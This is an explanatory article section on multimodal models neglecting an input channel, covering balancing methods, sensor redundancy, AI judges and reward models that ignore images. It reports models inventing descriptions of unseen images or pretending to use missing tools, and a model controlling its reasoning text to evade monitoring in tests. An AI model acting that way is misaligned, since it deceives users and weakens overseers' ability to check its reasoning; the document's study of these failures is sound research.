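OGM and the probe-guided boost both try to bring the channels closer to equal, but the human standard is to weight each channel by its reliability. If a voice reveals an emotion far better than a face, a good listener should rely mostly on the voice. In that case, a method that slows the voice encoder's training until the two channels are equal makes the system worse.

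*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) makes the related criticism that balancing methods wrongly treat how fast a channel fits the training data as a measure of how much it helps on new data. Speech researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s when they combined sound with lip movements. How well each channel's model explained its own signal was a poor guide to how much weight the channel deserved.

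Kaffeza and colleagues compared several balancing methods with plain joint training on two collections of opinion videos, CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI. With text and video from CMU-MOSI, joint training reached 74.35% accuracy, and the balancing methods scored between 73.50% and 75.51%. Training each encoder separately before joint training did slightly better, at 75.72%. With sound and video, every balancing method did worse than joint training. On CMU-MOSEI, no method changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points with either pair of channels.

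In two artificial tasks, OGM-GE slowed down a quickly learned channel by similar amounts whether the channel was useful or misleading. When the channel's pattern also held in the test data, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. When the pattern was a shortcut that failed in the test data, accuracy stayed at 10.1%, so the method didn't help even when slowing the channel was the right thing to do.

In the second task, as in the two-coin example, a model needed both channels to tell which one held the answer. Joint training reached 88%, and adding OGM reduced this to 76%.

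Using Adam weakens the comparison on real data. If Adam cancels most changes to the size of a gradient, OGM may have done little there because its changes hardly reached the weights. The drop in performance on Kinetics-Sounds, where Vo and colleagues used plain gradient descent, suggests that the criticism holds without Adam too, but the gain on CREMA-D counts against it. These results suggest that balancing helps when a useful channel is badly undertrained, and that the methods can't detect when that is the case.

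Kaffeza and colleagues prefer to estimate each channel's usefulness on held-out data, separately for each example. They calculate that the best single set of weights gives 79.9% on CMU-MOSI with all three channels, while choosing the best weights for each example gives 88.6%. Most of that gap may be unattainable, because the second figure comes from choosing weights using the correct answer. Trying several weightings on each example and keeping whichever one is right raises the score even if the differences between them are noise. In their own test, weights chosen on held-out data did no better than weights based on training loss.

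### Estimating the quality of each channel

One reply to this criticism is to let the weights depend on the input. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, add known amounts of noise to pictures and sounds and train a small network to estimate how much noise each one contains. Their method, UDML, then sets each channel's weight in proportion to

1 / (estimated noise² × dependence)

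The first factor resembles reliability in the human weighting rule. Dependence measures how much the model's output changes when the channel is missing. Wei and colleagues include dependence because a channel that is hard to learn can be trained poorly and then also given a low weight when it looks uncertain.

UDML reached 70.02% on CREMA-D, compared with 58.83% for ordinary late fusion. When noise affected half of the data, it still reached 67.53%, while the best earlier method fell from 68.56% to 60.32%. It also handled a kind of noise it hadn't trained on. As the picture got noisier, the weight UDML gave it fell smoothly towards zero, as the ideal observer's would, and a fixed boost can't adjust in this way.

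The method can still weaken a channel that the model is right to rely on. On clean CREMA-D clips, the model's dependence was 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for the picture. Dividing by these numbers gives the picture 80% of the weight and the sound 20%. If the model relied on sound because voices are more informative in these clips, this correction removes a justified preference and could lower accuracy. The correction did help on noisy clips, where removing the dependence factor lowered accuracy from 67.53% to 64.10%.

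A clean signal isn't necessarily a reliable cue either. A sharp picture of the back of someone's head has no noise but shows almost nothing about their mood. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also give too little weight to examples of rare categories because those examples look uncertain.

### When amplification backfires

Any method that amplifies a channel by a fixed amount also amplifies its errors. Suppose a faulty camera gives a yellow banana a faint blue tint. The question alone favours "yellow" over "blue" by 2.5, and the tinted picture shifts the balance towards "blue" by 1, so the model answers "yellow" by a margin of 1.5. If contrastive decoding triples the weight of the picture, the shift becomes 3 and the model answers "blue".

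Engineers could use weights like those Barua and colleagues measured to estimate how much to amplify a channel. If a model gives image evidence 0.6 of its proper weight, multiplying that weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, would restore it, and a larger factor would make the model trust images too much. The correct factor differs between models and perhaps between tasks, so they would have to measure it.

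Probe-guided boosting has the same flaw during training. It doesn't distinguish an undertrained channel from one with little useful information, and Vo and colleagues state that it would amplify a channel of pure noise. In robots, π0.5 tends to reach for a moved object's old position. CAG strengthens whatever shift the instruction causes, so it could pull the arm harder towards that position. Fang and colleagues propose adjusting w according to the policy's uncertainty or how much the image and instruction conflict, but leave this to future work.

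## The argument that channel neglect is a safety problem

A robot arm that picks up the wrong cup does little harm. The case for treating channel neglect as a safety problem, and not only as a source of wrong answers, has four premises:

1. Some channels carry information that safety depends on, such as a stop command, an alarm, a second sensor or a medical scan.
2. Ordinary tests don't reveal that a model neglects such a channel, because the channels agree in them.
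3. Once people use the model, cases arise in which the channels disagree or one of them fails.
4. The model's explanation of its answer doesn't reveal which channel it used.

If all four premises hold, a model can pass its tests while neglecting a channel that matters, and nobody has reason to suspect it until something goes wrong. The argument also assumes that nothing outside the model catches the error. The premises hold much better for some systems than for others, so the argument works better when applied to one system at a time than to AI models in general.

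### A second sensor that the model doesn't use

Suppose a machine has two sensors that detect people in its path, and it stops if either one does. Each sensor misses a person 1% of the time, and the misses are independent. The machine fails to stop only when both sensors miss, which happens 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). Now suppose that a trained model decides when to stop and has learned to use only the first sensor. The machine then fails to stop 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. An inspector who works from the design documents will still calculate a failure rate of 0.01%, because the documents show both sensors connected.

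Partial neglect also loses most of the benefit. If the model responds to the second sensor only half the time when the first one misses, it fails about 0.5% of the time, which is still fifty times the rate in the documents. But real sensors often fail together. If fog blinds both in 0.1% of cases and their other misses are independent, a machine that uses both fails about 0.11% of the time. Ignoring one sensor then raises the failure rate only about ninefold.

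The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle at which air meets the wings. Its MCAS software, which could push the nose down automatically, used only one at a time. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS before the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, so engineers could find its reliance on a single sensor by reading the design. A trained network that receives both readings may learn to depend on one without anyone choosing this.

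Engineers can avoid much of the problem by keeping critical signals out of the model. The emergency stop on an industrial robot normally cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit, so it works regardless of what the model has learned. This answers the first premise very well for stop buttons and force limits, but it doesn't help when the safe action depends on what someone means. A circuit can't act on "not that bottle, that one is bleach", so the model has to process that instruction.

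### Tests in which everything works

If both sensors work throughout a test, a model that uses one scores the same as a model that uses both. A longer test may not help, because a sensor that fails once in 100,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of failing during 10,000 runs. The robot policy π0.5 did very well on the standard tasks, but Fang and colleagues found that it rarely carried out new instructions in familiar scenes.

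This premise describes what developers usually do, which could change. A few hundred swapped pairs are enough to detect strong neglect of one channel. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports that the researchers who ran the missing-image experiments want tests with a channel removed to become routine. If that happened, the second premise would be much weaker.

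The argument would still hold, because detecting neglect requires swapping a channel's input, not just removing it, and somebody has to think of the right swap. A robot with five channels has ten pairs that could disagree, and each pair can disagree in many ways.

### Corrections almost always conflict with something

Channel neglect matters when channels disagree, which may be rare outside the laboratory. A backup sensor can agree with the other sensors for years, but corrections often conflict with a robot's other inputs. People tell a robot to stop when nothing else has stopped it, and an alarm is most useful when the other instruments look normal. A robot could therefore appear to obey every routine instruction, because the scene suggests the same action, yet ignore most of the instructions that people give to prevent harm.

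A model should overrule a broken sensor, so a conflict between channels isn't always dangerous. The third premise matters only when the model follows the less reliable channel.

### Explanations that fit an unseen picture

A model's explanation is easy to read but can mislead about which channel the model used. When Asadi and colleagues asked models questions about images without sending the images, the models often described an image that would justify the answer instead of saying they had guessed from the wording. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images.

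That finding doesn't show that explanations are equally unreliable when the image is present. An explanation can contain a clue that the model is neglecting a channel, as when a model asked about a sound writes that it can see a helicopter. But we learn little when there is no such clue, and many robot policies output only movements, with no explanation.

Auditors also can't safely assume that reading a model's reasoning will get easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor did. The evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't directly show which input channel a model uses. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

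### A scan that never reaches the model

When a patient's scan fails to upload, the model's most important input channel is empty. If the model then invents a diagnosis, as Gemini 3 Pro often did, the lost file could send a healthy person to hospital. The Decoder notes that apps calling a model through an API and agents using tools may have difficulty confirming that an image arrived.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave the model questions about missing images during training and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't answer them. OpenAI then removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and classified 9% of gpt-5-thinking's answers as deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3.

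Anthropic's models have also improved. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and it avoided inventing the missing content 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model.

Even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose an app handles a million images a day and loses one in 10,000, so 100 requests a day reach the model without an image. At the rates OpenAI measured, o3 would give 87 deceptive answers a day and gpt-5-thinking 9.

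These gains may not carry over to other images. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 was among the models that often described images they hadn't been given. The researchers counted errors differently and tested much more than charts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that training on one kind of missing input solves the problem for all kinds.

Progress hasn't been steady either. In a related test, Anthropic asked models to do tasks with tools they didn't have. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided pretending to use them 35.1% of the time, the newer Opus 4.6 only 26.0%, and Mythos Preview 84.8%.

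It is hard to tell from the GPT-6 Astra system card whether OpenAI's gain has lasted. The vision section reports tests of disallowed requests that combine text and images, and the section on deceiving users covers coding tasks and cases where a search tool is unavailable. Neither reports results for missing images or for images that conflict with the text. More generally, safety training done mostly in text may carry over unevenly to other channels.

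The best safeguard against a lost upload is probably a check outside the model. An app can confirm that a file exists, opens and isn't blank before asking the model for a diagnosis. This check doesn't help when the scan arrives but the model ignores it and answers from the patient's written symptoms.

### A new instruction in a familiar kitchen

Suppose a kitchen robot has always put a certain pan on the stove, and someone tells it to put the pan in the sink because the stove is already on. In tests like this, π0.5 usually kept doing the old task. The first three premises fit this case well, and the robot gives no written explanation to inspect.

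The evidence doesn't yet cover the case that matters most for safety, which is interrupting a robot mid-movement to correct or stop it. Fang and colleagues gave each new instruction at the start of a trial, so we don't know whether a correction halfway through would work better or worse. The trials with a few extra demonstrations suggest that a robot trained on several tasks in each scene would probably do better.

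One of their smaller results also matters for safety. In 50 trials without an instruction, π0.5 still reached mostly for the object it had practised with. If a microphone failed and the robot received an empty sentence, it would probably start work instead of waiting. A line of code that blocks movement when there is no instruction would prevent this, but no check that simple can detect whether the arm is carrying out an instruction it did receive.

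### Judges that prefer the more detailed answer

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, to compare models and to produce rewards for training. If the grading model neglects the image, its errors can affect every model trained on its grades.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a picture and two answers, and asked which answer was better. They measured how often the judges agreed with human choices, where random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the judges' accuracy on one of the two benchmarks.

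| Judge | With the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% |

Small drops like these are only weak evidence of neglect. More convincing evidence comes from splitting the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one richer in detail, context and explanation. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative without seeing the pictures. As a judge, it agreed with people on 85.3% of the pairs in which they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% of those in which they preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

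People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs, so a program that always chose it would score slightly higher than any of the eight judges in the study. When Zou and colleagues balanced the pairs so that people preferred the more informative answer in only half of them, the judges' accuracy dropped to about 55%.

The picture had some influence on the judges, because their preference for informative answers grew by up to 18.6 points when they couldn't see it. The study's description of the judges as "nearly blind" is therefore too strong. Length explains part of the preference but not most of it, since the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between the two groups fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the answers were of similar length.

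Zou and colleagues also propose a remedy called BIRCH. The judge first corrects both answers against the picture and merges them into one reference, then compares the original answers with that reference. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. The method roughly doubled the time per judgment for the one model they timed.

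### A plausible reason is often enough

These judges are no longer the newest, but many recent ones have a related weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models tend to describe incorrectly. Each question came with a proposed answer, which was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. Each judge accepted or rejected each answer both with and without a supporting explanation.

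| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The judges accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Adding one made them more likely to accept both wrong and right answers, so accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the change.

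Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from its threshold for accepting an answer, c:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. The average rates in the table give d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46 without an explanation, and d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84 with a plain one. With the explanation, judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before but accepted much more readily, so the result is poor evidence that explanations make judges use the picture less.

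It is still a problem for training. If acceptance earned a reward, a wrong answer would earn it 70% of the time with a plain explanation and 58% without one. Training would then favor justifying answers, whether or not the justification matched the picture. This also makes it less likely that a second model could detect channel neglect from the first model's explanations.

Some newer judges seem to resist this effect, but a developer can't assume that a new one will. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and slightly more when they came with one. GPT-5.6 Luna also rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations, although Cai and colleagues found that explanations misled it on a separate data set.

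Judging pictures remains difficult for strong models too. *MJ1* (2026) reports accuracy of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a more recent test of judges, and about 64% for the best open models.

### Rewards that don't require looking

Some developers train a dedicated reward model to score answers, using pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built such models from InternVL2-8B, a VLM, training one on each of three public collections of ranked answers about pictures. They tested each model on new pairs from its own collection and on pairs from the other two.

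The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own collections and 68.1% on the others. The pictures contributed very little to the higher figure, since models trained and tested without them scored only 1.2 points lower on their own collections. Patterns in the wording of the ranked answers gave away the preferred one, so the reward models could learn those patterns instead of checking the picture.

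The rejected answers in one collection, POVID, were good answers with false details added. These details were often irrelevant to the question, and the reward model apparently learned to penalize irrelevant description. It ranked every new POVID pair correctly but scored 47.8% on one of the other collections, which is worse than guessing.

To measure reliance on text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only version of each reward model on the same pairs. They then split the unfamiliar pairs by whether the text-only version ranked them correctly. The full model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only version got wrong. Some of that gap would probably appear even without a shared shortcut, because two imperfect models tend to make mistakes on the same examples. But the gap reached 57.5 points in one case, which is hard to explain by that tendency alone.

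The twin also provides a remedy. During training, each example gets the weight

weight = twin's loss / (twin's loss + full model's loss)

An example gets a weight of 0.25 if the twin's loss is 0.1 and the full model's is 0.3, and a weight of 0.75 if those losses are 1.5 and 0.5. The full model therefore learns mostly from examples whose answers are hard to predict from the text alone. This weighting raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar ones by 1.2 points.

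A bad reward model can make a model's answers worse. InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of vision, without a reward model. When an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V collection chose from 64 answers to each question, the score fell to 39.9. With the reweighted version, it rose to 44.5. Reward models trained on the other two collections raised the score with either method, so the harm depends on the training data.

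Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained a small VLM on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards. When tested with diagrams, versions trained without them had improved 57% as much as versions trained with them. Much of the gain therefore did not come from practice at reading diagrams.

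A reward that gives two channels equal weight can still push a model to use one more than the other. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), a judge scored a model's descriptions of what it saw and what it heard, and the two scores had equal weight. The judge awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score. Training increased the picture's effect on the model's answers but didn't change the effect of the sound.

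A judge that has the correct answer doesn't need the picture, so leaving it out is a sensible way to save computation. *VisionThink* (2025) uses a judge that reads only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and a check of 1,000 cases found no wrong verdicts. The risk arises when the judge has no reference answer and the picture is the only way to check the model's answer.

### What accident records can show

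A model that sometimes neglects an alarm might still be safer than the operator it replaces, since people miss signals too. But people's lapses are at least partly independent. If two operators each miss an alarm 5% of the time, independently of each other, both miss it in 0.25% of cases. Two copies of a model that has learned to ignore the alarm will both miss it, as will every other copy in use.

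The evidence that channel neglect could cause serious harm comes from benchmarks, simulators and laboratory robots, not from accidents that investigators have traced to a neglected channel in a trained model. This is a weakness in the argument. Such accidents may be rare, engineers may keep these models away from dangerous jobs, or other safeguards may work. Investigators may also fail to recognise the cause. Unless they have the original inputs and the exact version of the model, they can't change one channel and run the case again to establish the cause, so they can only record that the model made a mistake.

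Article 15 of the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions technical redundancy as one way to achieve this. It doesn't specify a test in which one input channel is missing or contradicts another. Without such a test, a company could cite a second sensor as evidence of redundancy even if its model never uses that sensor.
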